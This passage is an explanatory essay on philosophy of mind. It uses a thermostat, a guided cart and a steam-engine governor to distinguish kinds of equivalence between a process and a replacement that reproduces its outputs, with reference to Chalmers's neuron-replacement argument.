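# Can sensors and actuators that reproduce a process's outputs replace the process itself?

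## Outputs, internal dynamics and kinds of equivalence

Replacement arguments in the philosophy of mind concern what would happen to a person's thoughts and experiences if devices replaced the person's neurons. Each device would measure its neuron's inputs and produce the outputs the neuron would have produced. Engineers routinely make such swaps in simpler systems, and the swaps mostly succeed by the engineers' own standard, which is that the machine keeps doing its job. Whether anything else stays the same depends on what "the same" means, and even for a household thermostat the phrase can have four different meanings.

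### A thermostat with a new inside

An old-fashioned wall thermostat contains a strip of two metals bonded together, often brass and invar (a nickel-iron alloy that barely expands with heat). When the room warms, the brass lengthens more than the invar and the strip bends. When it bends far enough, it opens an electrical contact and the furnace stops. When the room cools, the strip straightens and the contact closes again. *Thermostats*, an overview from the engineering association IEEE, describes the modern substitute, in which a separate electronic thermometer measures the temperature, a chip compares the reading with the chosen temperature, and a relay (an electrically driven switch) turns the furnace on and off.

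The electronic thermometer is a sensor, which the glossary entry *sensor* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines as a device whose voltage or current represents a physical property such as temperature. The relay is an actuator, which NIST defines as the mechanism by which a control system acts on its environment. The bimetal strip does both jobs in one piece of metal, and no voltage represents the temperature. The thermometer, chip and relay together form a replacement part, a device that senses what the original part received and acts on the surroundings as the original would have.

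An output is an effect that a part has on things outside it. A thermostat's obvious output is the state of its contact, open or closed. Internal dynamics are the physical changes inside a system that lead from its inputs to its outputs, and the laws those changes follow. In a bimetallic thermostat, heat flows into a strip of two metals, the metals expand unequally, and the strip bends. In an electronic thermostat, a resistance changes, a chip compares two numbers, and a current magnetizes a coil. Both sequences start with a change in temperature and end with the contact opening or closing, but the steps in between have very little in common.

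Matching even the contact takes more care than this suggests. In 1983 the National Bureau of Standards, in *Low-Voltage Room Thermostat Performance*, reported tests on four commercial thermostats. (The Bureau is NIST under its earlier name.) The strip in each one lagged behind the air. If *A* is the air temperature, *T* the strip's temperature and τ the strip's time constant, then

d*T*/d*t* = (*A* − *T*)/τ

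and τ came out between 15 and about 22 minutes. The contact opens when *T* climbs past the set temperature plus a margin, which was between 1.2 and 1.7 °F, and it stays open until *T* falls below the set temperature itself. One of the four had a time constant of 15 minutes, a set temperature of 75.6 °F and a margin of 1.5 °F. Let it settle at 74 °F, raise the air suddenly to 80 °F, and the equation gives about eleven minutes before the contact opens (with a small internal heater, of which more below, switched off). A bare electronic thermometer that follows the air within seconds would open it almost at once.

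So the chip has to compute the lag. It keeps a running number that trails the measured air temperature as the strip's temperature would have, and uses that number to determine when to switch. It also has to store whether the contact is open or closed, because within the margin the contact can be in either state, depending on the recent past.

### Four kinds of equivalence

The weakest kind of equivalence is producing the same outputs on one actual run. On a hot July day, the strip holds the contact open from morning to night. An empty plastic case would have done the same, and the furnace's record for that day would have been identical. Matching the strip's outputs on a winter day takes a little more equipment, such as a clock and a list of the times at which the strip switched. The case and the clock lack the strip's counterfactual profile, which is what it would have done if its inputs,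 parts or surroundings had been different. If someone had opened a window in January, the strip would have closed the contact, but the clock would have kept following its list.

Output equivalence is a stronger condition. Two systems are output equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs over a stated range of conditions, including inputs that never occur. An input here is a whole history of temperatures from a given starting state, because the strip's lag makes its output depend on past temperatures. Whether two systems are equivalent can depend on the stated range. A chip with the lag programmed in might match the strip from 50 to 90 °F while its battery lasts, but the strip needs no power supply, so they stop matching when the battery dies. Anyone who calls them equivalent is assuming a charged battery and should state that assumption.

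Two output-equivalent systems can still differ in causal organization, the pattern of cause and effect among a system's parts, inputs and outputs, whatever the parts are made of. The philosopher David Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, specifies such a pattern by listing the system's components, the possible states of each, and a set of rules. The rules state how each component's next state depends on the inputs and the previous states of all the components, and how the outputs depend on the components. The old thermostat has at least three relevant components: the strip, the contact and the small heater. The heater is a resistor near the strip that warms up while the furnace runs, so that the contact opens before the room overshoots the set temperature. The contact controls the heater, the heater and the room air warm the strip, and the strip moves the contact.

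A chip could copy that pattern with three memory cells, each updated from the others by the corresponding rule. It could also produce the same outputs without the pattern. If each of the three components has ten states, a single component with a thousand states can encode every combination, and one rule can take it from each combination to the next. Chalmers (2012) points out in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, written in 1993, that every finite machine with many interacting parts has a one-part counterpart with the same input-output behavior but no interaction among separate parts.

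Real thermostats show a milder version of this. The National Bureau of Standards compared two models of how the heater acts. In one, the heater warms the air around the strip, and its heat reaches the strip with the same lag as the heat of the room. In the other, the heat passes directly into the strip by conduction, without that lag. If the heater stays on long enough while the room temperature is steady or slowly rising, the equations for both models converge on the same strip temperature. They give different results when the thermostat cycles on and off. The Bureau's engineers considered the strip's own temperature difficult or impossible to measure directly, so they simulated both models and compared the switching with that of real devices. The direct-conduction model generally came closer. A difference in organization may therefore be undetectable in the outputs over a narrow range of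 conditions but detectable over a wider one. The one-part machine is a harder case because no range of inputs would reveal the difference.

Causal organization must be described at a stated grain, which is how finely the description divides the system into parts. At the coarsest grain, the thermostat is one part that opens and closes. At a finer grain it is a strip, a heater and a contact, and at a still finer one it is billions of metal crystals pulling on each other. If the grain is coarse enough, having the same organization requires little more than having the same outputs, while at a fine enough grain almost nothing except another bimetal strip qualifies. Chalmers chooses a grain fine enough to fix a system's behavioral capacities and dispositions, and he guesses that for a brain the level of neurons will do. Two systems are functional isomorphs if they share their organization at such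 a grain and are in corresponding states at the time. Read literally, this condition would admit the one-part machine, since a thousand-state description fixes the thermostat's behavior. The earlier-written paper rules that machine out by requiring each component in the description to correspond to a separate physical region of the system.

The pattern must also hold counterfactually. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that nearly any object carries out nearly any simple program, because one can take the successive states of a wall between 12:00 and 12:10, for example, and label them to match the program's steps. By that reasoning, a wall could share a thermostat's organization for ten minutes. Chalmers replies that the labels describe only the sequence of states that actually occurred. To have the organization, a system must be one that would reliably go into the right next state for every combination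 of state and input in the program, including those that never occurred. The wall doesn't meet this condition, and neither does the empty case in July.

The last kind of equivalence is having the same physical dynamics. A chip with three memory cells, wired to depend on one another as the old thermostat's strip, heater and contact do, has the thermostat's causal organization at the level of those three parts, but nothing in it expands or bends. Getting the same physical dynamics would require installing a second bimetal thermostat of the same make.

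These four kinds of equivalence run from weaker to stronger only for a part that sits in the same place and connects to the same neighbors. A set of water tanks and valves might be organized like a thermostat but unable to run a furnace, because a description of organization doesn't specify what the inputs and outputs physically are. A program on an unconnected laptop is even further from being able to run one. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (1994), in *Levels of Functional Equivalence in Reverse Bioengineering*, distinguishes equivalence of function in the world from the merely formal equivalence of a simulation, whose symbols someone can interpret as hot or cold. A replacement part has to be equivalent in the world, so it needs sensors and actuators at its edges.

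Harnad (2001), in *Minds, Machines and Turing*, also describes five levels at which a machine could match people. The first is a toy model of some fragment of human ability. The second matches a person in written conversation over a lifetime, and the third also matches everything a body can do. The fourth adds internal microfunction, and the fifth matches a person in every respect that anyone could detect. Harnad stops at the third level and considers the demands above it arbitrary. Chalmers cannot stop there, because his argument depends on what happens between the inputs and the outputs.

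### Where the part ends

All these comparisons assume that someone has already decided where the part ends. If the part is the whole thermostat and the contact is its only output, the electronic version can match the old one. But the two devices also differ in heat and magnetism. The strip in the old one gives off and absorbs a little heat, many old models contain a magnet that snaps the contact shut, and the relay in the new one has its own magnetic field. People leave these effects off the list of outputs because nothing else in the house responds to them. If a compass hangs beside the thermostat, the magnetic field belongs on the list, and the replacement gets that output wrong.

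If we consider the small heater alone, the output that matters is warmth. In the four thermostats of 1983, the heater raised the strip's temperature by between 5.2 and 7.6 °F when left on, several times the switching margin. A replacement that drew the same current but stayed cool would match the wiring diagram, yet the contact would open late and the room would overheat.

The same warmth can be a side effect at one boundary and an output at another, depending on what lies beyond the boundary. A wiring diagram is not enough to list a neuron's outputs. The silicon chip in Chalmers's thought experiment has tiny transducers, which convert signals from one physical form to another, to receive and emit electrical signals and chemical ions. Chalmers adds that if glial cells (the brain's other main class of cells) turn out to play a real role, they too will count as components and be replaced. This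 policy is consistent, but it leaves the list of outputs provisional until someone has found everything the neighboring cells respond to.

### Qualia, functionalism and two claims about replacement

Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks to someone or how a headache throbs. Chalmers contrasts them with what he calls psychological properties, such as learning, belief and perception, which he defines by what a state does. Someone has learned a route if past trips now guide the next one, whatever material stores the memory. Describing a headache only by its causes and the groaning it produces seems to leave out how it feels. This is why replacing a process raises a question about qualia that it doesn't obviously raise about learning.

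Functionalism is the view that a state's causal role determines which mental state it is. In a simplified example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004), pain is the state that tends to be caused by bodily injury and to cause a belief that something is wrong with the body, a desire to be rid of the state, anxiety, and, if no stronger desire prevents it, wincing or moaning. Certain nerve fibers may play this role in people. If a silicon process played it in a hypothetical Martian, the Martian would be in pain too. Functionalism grew partly out of the failure of behaviorism, which tried to define mental states by dispositions to behave. A good actor can acquire the disposition to wince without being in pain, and a determined patient can suppress it while in pain. Functionalists therefore define a mental state partly by its relations to other internal states. An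 early version compared the mind to a machine whose table of instructions gives the next state and the output for each internal state and input. The thermostat's contact follows a small table of this kind, in which the contact stays as it was, open or closed, while the strip's temperature is within the margin.

A functional isomorph of a person, if one could be built, would by definition behave as the person does. Even someone who is sure that silicon feels nothing can accept this. Chalmers defends the much stronger claim that the isomorph would also have experiences qualitatively identical to the person's. On this view, experience is an organizational invariant, a property that survives any change that preserves the causal organization. Critics reply that the isomorph might have no experience at all (absent qualia) or might experience blue where the person experiences red (inverted qualia).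 Chalmers grants that both descriptions are intelligible but argues that the laws of nature in the actual world rule them out. One can accept his claim without accepting the functionalist view that experience is nothing more than a causal role.

Neither claim implies that matching behavior, however it is produced, is enough to match experience. Chalmers rejects that as a foundation, since a giant table of stored answers might behave like a person and have no mind. An objection to judging minds by their outputs alone therefore does not refute his position. A critic has to show that something can be lost even when the causal organization is preserved. It remains to be settled which properties of the original a replacement part keeps by matching its outputs, and which it keeps only by matching its causal organization too. It is also unsettled whether a person's experience is among either set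 of properties or is lost when the physical dynamics are not preserved.

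## A vehicle guided by a rail, colored marks, GPS and inertial sensors

An electronic thermostat responds to room temperature, just as the bimetal one it replaces does. Replacing the part that steers a vehicle, however, can change what the vehicle responds to. A rail's shape sets the route, so a designer who removes the rail has to store the route somewhere else, as in the following invented example.

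An electric cart carries parts 60 meters across an open yard, from a shed to a gate. The route runs north for 20 meters, shifts 5 meters to the left in an S-bend, and runs north again to the gate. A motor turns the rear wheels and moves the cart at 2 meters per second, so the trip takes 30 seconds. The five versions of the cart differ only in their steering. The output that matters is the cart's path over the ground. A later version matches the original, which runs on a rail, if it stays within half a meter of the path the original would have taken in the same conditions. The first few seconds after a push don't count, because the cart may still be steering back.

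### A rail and a line of paint

In the first version, a steel rail runs along the route, and two small guide wheels on the cart's front axle press against the sides of the rail. Where the rail curves left, it pushes the guide wheels left, and they turn the axle, which steers the cart. A spring holds the axle straight when nothing pushes on it. The cart has a motor to move it forward, but no sensor, memory or computer.

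All the information about the route is therefore in the rail. The philosopher John Haugeland made the same point about roads in a 1990s essay, which McKinney (2022) quotes at length in *The Philosopher's Path to San Jose*. Haugeland gets to San Jose by picking Interstate 80 South, staying on it and getting off at the end. He observes that the road's shape is about as complex as the task, and that staying on the road takes constant interaction with that shape. Much of the information that lets him get there is, in his words, "encoded in the road". Haugeland used the example to argue that intelligence is partly out in the world. The argument about the cart relies only on his point about information, which someone can accept while believing that intelligence is entirely in the head.

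For the second version, workers take up the rail and paint a blue mark every half meter where it ran, with a red one at the gate. A camera on the front of the cart detects the marks 3 meters ahead, up to 75 centimeters to either side. The computer's memory holds the meanings of the two colors (blue for the line, red for stop) and a steering rule. If a mark is *d* meters away and lies *e* meters to one side of the cart's center line, one circle passes through both the cart and the mark and starts in the direction the cart is facing. Its radius is

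*r* = *d*² / 2*e*

and the computer turns the front wheels to follow that circle. For a mark 3 meters away and 10 centimeters to the left, *r* is 45 meters. If the axles are 1.5 meters apart, that takes about two degrees of steering. A small electric motor turns the wheels, and the computer repeats the calculation many times a second. If no mark is in view, it holds the wheels straight, as the spring did.

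Factories have long used vehicles like this. *Mobile Robot Positioning* (Borenstein, Everett and colleagues, 1997) mentions automated guided vehicles that follow magnetic tape, buried wires or painted stripes. The survey excludes them on the grounds that they are not freely programmable and cannot change their path to avoid an obstacle. The cart with the camera has the same limits. It has a sensor, a computer and an actuator, but the shape of its route is still on the ground, in paint instead of steel. Nothing in the cart's memory describes the route, and the cart never calculates where in the yard it is.

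### A map in memory

The third version works without a line on the ground. Before the workers scrub off the paint, a surveyor measures the position of each mark, and the computer stores the 120 or so pairs of coordinates as a map. A GPS receiver on the cart picks up radio signals from satellites. It calculates the distance to each satellite from the signal's travel time, then uses several of these distances to calculate its own position. An ordinary phone's position can be several meters out, so the cart needs the more accurate kind of receiver that surveyors use. Successive positions give the direction of travel.

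The computer finds the point on the map about 3 meters ahead of the cart, calculates how far that point lies to the left or right, and applies the same steering rule as before. The same motor turns the front wheels. The only change is that *e* now comes from comparing a measured position with a stored one instead of from a picture of the ground.

The third version of the cart stores the shape of its route in memory, while the first two follow a rail or paint in the yard. Changing one thing at a time confirms this. Moving the rail or the paint by a meter moves the path of the corresponding cart by a meter, but moving the third cart's path requires changing the coordinates in its memory. The third cart still depends on its surroundings to find out where it is, because it gets that information from satellites.

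### Inertial guidance and its drift

The fourth version uses the same map but replaces the GPS receiver with inertial sensors. Accelerometers measure the cart's acceleration, and gyroscopes measure how fast it is turning. Someone enters the starting position and direction by hand. The computer adds up the turning to get the current direction, adds up the acceleration to get velocity, and adds up the velocity to get position. It then compares that position with the map and steers as before. Borenstein and colleagues consider it an advantage that this method needs no external references. The ground still pushes on the tires, and the accelerometers respond to the resulting acceleration, but nothing outside the cart indicates where the route is or where the cart is.

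The price is an error that grows during the trip. Suppose an accelerometer has a constant bias *b*, so that it always reads slightly too high by that amount. After *t* seconds the computed velocity is wrong by *bt*. Adding up that growing error gives

position error = ½*bt*²

With *b* = 0.001 m/s², about a ten-thousandth of the acceleration due to gravity, the error is 1.8 meters after one minute, 180 meters after ten minutes and about 6.5 kilometers after an hour. For the cart's 30-second trip it is 45 centimeters, so the cart just stays within its half-meter limit if there are no other errors. At half the speed, the trip would take a minute and the cart would miss by 1.8 meters. The computer would not detect the error in either case, because it steers to keep the *computed* position on the stored line.

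Many real sensors do worse than this. USAFA ECE's *Inertial Error Growth and State Propagation*, teaching material from the US Air Force Academy, uses an example bias of 0.02 m/s², which would put the cart 9 meters off at the gate. The notes also describe a less direct error that comes from the gyroscopes. If the computer's estimate of level is slightly tilted, it treats part of gravity as sideways motion. A tilt of only 0.006 degrees produces a false acceleration of 0.001 m/s². A constant gyroscope bias makes the tilt grow, and over short periods the position error then grows with the cube of time, as Inside GNSS's *Inertial Error Propagation* points out.

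Over longer trips, however, the simple formula ignores an effect that limits the error in real navigation near the Earth's surface. The Earth is round, so the direction of "down" changes as a vehicle travels, and a navigation computer uses its estimated position to decide which way gravity points. Suppose the estimate is *x* meters too far north. The computed direction of gravity is then off by an angle of *x*/*R*, where *R* is the Earth's radius. When the computer corrects the accelerometer readings for gravity, this mistake leaves a false acceleration of about *gx*/*R* toward the south, which pulls the estimate back. The error in the estimate therefore follows

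d²*x*/d*t*² = *b* − *gx*/*R*

Starting from zero error, the solution is

*x* = (*bR*/*g*)(1 − cos(*t*√(*g*/*R*)))

This oscillation is called the Schuler effect, and the textbook *Global Positioning Systems, Inertial Navigation, and Integration* gives its period as about 84.4 minutes. With the same bias as before, the error reaches about 1.3 kilometers after 42 minutes and then shrinks.

| Time | ½*bt*² | With the Schuler effect |
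|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 0.45 m | 0.45 m |
| 1 minute | 1.8 m | 1.8 m |
| 10 minutes | 180 m | 172 m |
| 1 hour | 6.5 km | 0.8 km |

The effect doesn't help the cart, because its trip ends long before the two columns diverge. Inside GNSS adds that the effect does little for lower-grade sensors in general, because its period is so long. It also applies only to horizontal errors, and errors in height grow unstably if nothing else corrects them. Borenstein and colleagues give about 1,850 meters per hour as the typical drift of an airliner's inertial system in the 1990s, when such a system cost $50,000 to $70,000. They also report that a cheaper system for robots, with a sensor to correct for tilt, drifted by 1 to 8 centimeters per second. At those rates the cart would be off by 30 centimeters to 2.4 meters when it reached the gate.

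### Stored commands and no sensing

The fifth version has no sensors. During one good trip with the GPS receiver, a recorder stores the steering angle and the power to the rear motor every tenth of a second, which gives 300 pairs of numbers. Then someone removes the receiver and the map. At the press of a button, a clock steps through the list and sends each pair to the motors. This is playback: a device produces a stored sequence of outputs without using any input. The computer doesn't calculate an offset or a position, and its memory contains steering and power settings instead of places along the route. These settings will trace the route only if the cart, its load and the ground are nearly the same as they were during the recording.

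Suppose a low battery makes the cart move 10 percent more slowly at the same power. The commands still arrive on schedule, so the cart starts its S-bend 2 meters early and covers less distance in each curve. It shifts about 4.1 meters to the left instead of 5. After the last command, it is nearly a meter to the right of the line and about 6 meters short of the gate. The versions with a camera or a GPS receiver would avoid these errors because they turn where the line turns, whatever their speed.

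Some faults cancel out. If the cart pulls to the right because its wheels differ slightly in size, the recording already includes the steering that corrected for this. But the same recording won't correct a second cart properly, because its wheels will have different flaws. Borenstein and colleagues describe a test in which robots drove around a square with 4-meter sides, tracking their position by counting wheel turns. Fixed flaws such as unequal wheels put their position estimates off by an average of 33 centimeters, and calibrating each robot reduced the error to 2.4 centimeters. Bumps and slipping wheels are harder to correct for because they vary from trip to trip. A bump that turned the cart by half a degree as it left the shed would leave it just over half a meter off at the gate.

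### Four changes to the trip

On an undisturbed trip, all five carts reach the gate by indistinguishable paths. But one matching run isn't enough to show that their outputs are equivalent, so the carts also need testing in other conditions.

The first test moves the last 20 meters of the rail or painted line a meter to the left, with a smooth join. If the cart uses neither, its stored map or commands stay unchanged. The second test blocks the satellite signal. In the third, someone pushes the cart on the first straight, hard enough to slide a cart without a rail 60 centimeters to the right, but without turning it. In the fourth, the cart starts a meter to the right of its usual place, facing the usual way, and nobody corrects the starting position in its memory.

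| Version | Line moved a meter | Satellite signal blocked | Pushed sideways | Started a meter off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | Follows the new line | No effect | Rail holds it on the line | Never touches the rail, drives straight on, misses the gate by 6 m |
| Colored marks | Follows the new line | No effect | Steers back | Marks out of view, drives straight on, misses the gate by 6 m |
| GPS and map | Keeps to the old line | Has no position and stops | Steers back | Steers onto the line and arrives |
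| Inertial sensors and map | Keeps to the old line | No effect | Steers back, apart from drift | Ends about 1 m off, plus or minus drift |
| Playback | Keeps to the old line | No effect | Ends about 60 cm off | Ends about 1 m off |

The rail-guided cart and the camera-guided cart that follows painted marks give matching results in all four tests. This makes them output equivalent under the conditions tested, but all the tests take place on a clear day. At night, or after a snowfall deep enough to hide the paint but not the rail, the camera-guided cart would drive straight on at the bend while the rail-guided cart followed it. A wider camera view would also make their results differ, because the camera-guided cart would then find the marks from a meter away and steer onto them.

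A cart can be a worse match for the original because it works better. The cart with GPS reaches the gate from a bad start, which the cart on the rail can't do. This makes it better for delivering parts, but it fails the test as a copy of the original.

The inertial cart and the playback cart get the same results in three of the four columns, apart from the inertial cart's drift. Only the push separates them clearly. When the inertial cart is pushed sideways, its accelerometers register the acceleration and its computer steers back. In the playback cart, no signal from the push reaches the steering. If the push had also turned the playback cart slightly, its offset from the path would have kept growing until it reached the gate. Someone could watch hundreds of smooth trips by both carts without learning that only the inertial cart corrects its errors.

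Designers can widen the range by combining methods. *Development of Stochastic IMU Error Models for INS/GNSS Integration* (2021) explains that satellite readings limit the drift of inertial sensors, while inertial sensors keep a vehicle going when something blocks the sky or someone jams the signal. A cart with both would pass the test in the second column, at least for a short blockage, but would still fail the test in the first. To pass that one, it would need something that responds to where the line on the ground is, such as a camera, or a surveyor who measures the new line and updates the map. With the surveyor, the path would depend on the line again, but only through a person's work and after a delay.

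The first column also bears on the argument in Andy Clark and David Chalmers's *The Extended Mind* (1998) that features of the surroundings can play an active part in thinking. They argue that when a person and an outside object work together closely, the object is as causally relevant as parts of the brain, because if it changes while the inside stays the same, "behavior may change completely". The carts with the rail and the paint fit this description. For the other three, moving a line on the ground changes nothing, and the equivalent change is an edit to the memory. The test can therefore show whether the information is outside the cart or in its memory. It doesn't settle whether something that steers behavior from outside is part of a mind or only a cause that acts on one.

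### Arriving on the path and being guided by the rail

Over a suitable range of conditions, the cart still arrives at the gate along the right path with every replacement, but it is no longer guided by the rail. We don't need a theory to tell these two properties apart. The first concerns only where the cart is, so a different steering mechanism can preserve it. The second requires the rail to do the steering, so the cart lost it when the workers took up the rail, however well it kept to the line afterwards.

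The two sides don't share a definition of consciousness, either by its results or by what causes them. Comparing it to arriving on the path assumes that only the results matter, while comparing it to being guided by the rail assumes that the cause matters. The cart illustrates both assumptions equally well, so it isn't evidence for either.

Researchers have defended positions that resemble each side. *A theory of neural emulators* (2024) conjectures that conscious states don't depend on the brain's own chain of causes, so an experience would still occur if equipment outside the brain drove the neurons through the right sequence of activity. On this view, the neurons must be active in the right order, much as the cart must pass through the right places, but it doesn't matter what makes them active. Andrés Gómez-Emilsson (2024) of the Qualia Research Institute argues in *Digital Sentience*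 that copying a system's responses to its inputs doesn't copy its internal causal structure, and that unified experiences may depend on that structure. To confirm that the structure had been copied, he says, one would also have to test how the system responds to unusual inputs such as X-rays, magnetic fields and particular isotopes of xenon.

*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) takes a position between these two. It accepts that a device that preserves only external behavior may lack the internal mechanism consciousness requires, but it denies that a difference in material is enough to rule consciousness out. On this view, the question is whether the new system has the relevant causal organization, including how it would respond to interventions on its parts.

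Chalmers's argument about replacing neurons also concerns causal organization, so the cart is a poor model of it. The four replacements did not preserve the original's organization, because they removed the rail and got the cart to the gate in other ways. A swap closer to his would keep the guide wheels and replace the steel rail with a row of small machines along the same line. Each machine would sense the force of the guide wheels and push back exactly as the steel would have. The cart would then pass or fail every test in the table just as the original does, and if someone moved the row a meter to the left, the cart would follow it. Whether it was still "guided by a rail" would depend on how strictly one used the word *rail*, but word use doesn't seem to settle whether a person with silicon neurons was still in pain.

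## Which properties survive replacement

Each new version of the cart had to find the route in a new way. The speed governor of a steam engine allows a cleaner swap, because the wheel it senses and the valve it moves can stay where they are while everything between them changes. Philosophers of cognitive science have argued about two such governors since 1995, when Tim van Gelder compared them in *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?*

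### Two governors for one engine

A steam engine speeds up when the machines it drives do less work and slows down when they do more, unless something adjusts the steam. James Watt's governor, which he adapted from a device in windmills, adjusts it automatically. The engine's flywheel turns an upright spindle. Two hinged arms hang from the spindle, each with a metal ball at the end. As the spindle speeds up, the balls swing outward and upward, and a linkage from the arms partly closes the steam valve. When the engine slows, the arms drop and the valve opens.

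Van Gelder's second governor is imaginary and works by calculation. The philosopher William Bechtel, in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, quotes its steps, which amount to this:

1. Measure the speed of the flywheel.
2. Compare it with the desired speed.
3. If they match, return to step 1. If not, measure the steam pressure, calculate how much it should change, and calculate how far to move the valve.
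4. Move the valve and return to step 1.

Suppose the desired speed is 30 revolutions per minute and the flywheel is turning at 31.5. The device subtracts 30 from 31.5, calculates the drop in pressure that would remove the difference, and closes the valve enough to produce that drop.

The mechanical governor has no such sequence of steps. Let θ be the angle between an arm and the spindle, ω the engine's speed in radians per second, *n* the number of turns the spindle makes for each turn of the flywheel, *l* the length of the arm, *g* the acceleration due to gravity and *r* the friction in the hinges. Then

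d²θ/d*t*² = (*n*ω)² cos θ sin θ − (*g*/*l*) sin θ − *r* dθ/d*t*

The first term on the right is the effect of the spinning, which drives the ball outward. The second is gravity, which pulls it back, and the third is friction. At a steady speed the arms stop rising or falling, so both derivatives are zero, and dividing by sin θ gives

cos θ = *g*/(*l* *n*²ω²)

If the arms are half a meter long and the spindle turns twice for each turn of the flywheel, then at a flywheel speed of 30 rpm the spindle turns at 6.28 radians per second, cos θ is 0.497, and the arms settle at about 60 degrees. They settle at 63 degrees at 31.5 rpm and at 57 degrees at 28.5 rpm. Below about 21 rpm, the formula would require a cosine greater than 1, and the arms hang straight down. The formula treats the arms as weightless, but an exercise in CodeCogs' *Centifugal and Inertia Engine Governors* includes their mass.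 By the exercise's formula, arms a tenth as heavy as the balls would hang about half a degree lower at 30 rpm.

The two governors do the same job, but they aren't output equivalent. Under a heavier load the engine needs more steam, so the valve has to stay further open. Watt's arms hold it further open only when they hang lower, which happens only when the engine runs more slowly. If a heavy load needs the valve opening that goes with an arm angle of 57 degrees, the engine settles at 28.5 rpm. The computational governor would measure the 1.5 rpm shortfall and keep correcting until it was gone. Like the cart that recovered from a bad start, it fails to reproduce the original's outputs because it performs better.

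A replacement part for Watt's governor would also have to let the engine slow down. One way to build it is to program the arm equation into a chip. A sensor measures the flywheel's speed, the chip updates a stored value of the arm angle θ a hundred times a second, and a motor moves the valve to where the arms would have put it. The steady-speed formula wouldn't be enough, because after a sudden change in speed, real arms with little friction overshoot and swing around their new angle, moving the valve with them. With these dimensions, they swing about once every 1.15 seconds.

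With this chip installed, the engine runs as it did before under every load, so the chip regulates it. But the chip is not a centrifugal governor, because no balls swing outward. Anyone can check both facts by looking at the engine.

### Whether the arms represent the speed

It is harder to say whether the arms had a third property, representing the engine's speed. Van Gelder used the two governors to argue that a mind might work without representations, meaning inner states that stand in for things outside. The computational governor has such a state, the number it stores for the flywheel's speed, but van Gelder denied that the angle of Watt's arms also represents the speed.

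One of his reasons is that the angle lags behind the speed whenever the speed changes, so the two don't correlate properly. Bechtel replies that a representation can be late or wrong and still be a representation. The arm equation gives Bechtel some further support. As long as the arms are off the vertical, solving it for ω gives the exact speed at any moment from the angle, its rate of change and its acceleration, so the arms' motion as a whole doesn't lag behind the speed.

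Van Gelder denies that the angle of the governor's arms represents the flywheel's speed, mainly because the angle and the speed continuously determine each other, a relation he considers too subtle for the concept of representation. Bechtel sees no conflict, since one thing can stand in for another and affect it at the same time. He points out that a flywheel's speed can't move a valve directly. Watt added the arms to turn the speed into an angle, which a linkage can use.

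For Bechtel, the angle of the governor's arms is a representation because of how the rest of the governor uses it. A stored number used the same way would also be a representation, so the property survives replacement. If van Gelder is right, the chip has a representation that the arms never had. The two philosophers agree about every movement of the machine and differ only on what should count as a representation. A dispute about whether a person with silicon neurons is in pain looks different, because there seems to be a further fact to be right or wrong about.

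Van Gelder's larger aim was to change how people model the mind. In *The dynamical hypothesis in cognitive science* (1998), he proposes that cognitive agents are dynamical systems rather than computers, and he presents this as an open empirical hypothesis.

### Implementing a computation

The chip that solves the arm equation and the spinning arms produce the same valve positions, and in Chalmers's terms they can also implement the same computation. A physical system implements a computation when its causal structure mirrors the computation's formal structure. The system's physical states must map to the computation's formal states. Wherever the formal rules lead from one state to another, being in the physical state that corresponds to the first must reliably cause the system to enter one that corresponds to the second.

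Chalmers uses the term "combinatorial-state automaton" for a formal description of a system's parts, their possible states and the rules they follow. A description of a very crude governed engine needs only two parts, the engine and the valve. The engine is slow or fast, the valve is open or closed, and the load, which is the input, is light or heavy. The engine will be fast at the next step if the valve is open and the load is light now, and slow otherwise. The valve will be closed at the next step if the engine is fast now, and open if it is slow.

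| State now (engine, valve) | Next state, light load | Next state, heavy load |
|---|---|---|
| slow, open | fast, open | slow, open |
| fast, open | fast, closed | slow, closed |
| fast, closed | slow, closed | slow, closed |
| slow, closed | slow, open | slow, open |

The automaton keeps cycling through all four states under a light load, but ends up slow with the valve open under a heavy load.

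Two lamps could implement this automaton as well as an engine could. The first lamp would be lit for "fast" and the second for "closed", a switch would stand for the load, and relays would connect them according to the two rules. Each of the table's eight entries has four possible results, so if the results were set by chance, the lamps would have a 1 in 65,536 chance of matching the whole table. For an automaton with 1,000 parts and ten states per part, Chalmers puts the odds of a chance match at less than one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ raised to the power of 10¹⁰⁰⁰. On his account, every object implements some simple computations, but very few implement a complex one.

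The arms of Watt's governor move smoothly, whereas an automaton jumps from state to state. Chalmers replies that his framework can be extended to continuous quantities and even to differential equations. He also argues that discrete steps are enough for a brain, because small enough steps approximate a smooth process to any accuracy, and the noise in a nervous system would swamp any remaining difference. A stepwise copy of a brain might then not do exactly what the brain would have done on a given occasion, but it would do something the brain might have done under slightly different noise. This is looser than strict output equivalence, but an ordinary brain would also fail the strict test if its noise were slightly different. Since Chalmers can count the spinning arms as implementing a computation, he doesn't need to choose between van Gelder's two governors as models of the mind.

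### Flying, digestion and minds

The two lamps share the crude engine's causal organization, but they don't regulate any steam. Chalmers accepts that most properties are not organizational invariants, meaning that a system can lose them while keeping its causal organization. If an airplane is moved to the ground while its parts keep the same pattern of interaction, it is no longer flying. If the parts of a digestive system are replaced with pieces of metal that interact in the same pattern, at some point it no longer breaks down food. Any stomach implements some computation, but that isn't what makes it digest, because a desktop computer could implement the same computation and digest nothing.

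Chalmers claims that mental properties, unlike flying, survive any change that keeps the system's organization, except for knowledge, which depends partly on the surroundings. If someone who knows that it is raining is taken indoors and the rain stops, they no longer know that it is raining, although nothing in their brain has to change. For states such as learning, he thinks the system's inner contribution survives such a change because their causal role defines them.

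That reasoning doesn't extend to experience, so digestion is a more worrying comparison for Chalmers than flying. An airplane stops flying because its surroundings change, whereas the metal stomach stops digesting because of what it is made of, and a critic will suspect that experience would stop in silicon for the same reason. Chalmers needs a separate argument to rule this out, and he bases it on imagined cases of gradual replacement.

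### Simulated planets and synthetic hearts

Harnad (2012), in *The Causal Topography of Cognition*, accepts that a computer can model almost any physical system, including a brain, and that a good enough model would explain how the system works. But he denies that running the model produces a mind. His main example is the solar system. A program can calculate the planets' orbits to any desired accuracy, using numbers to represent their masses and positions, but nothing in the computer orbits anything. The computer is also a physical system, but the differential equations that describe it are about its circuits, not planets.

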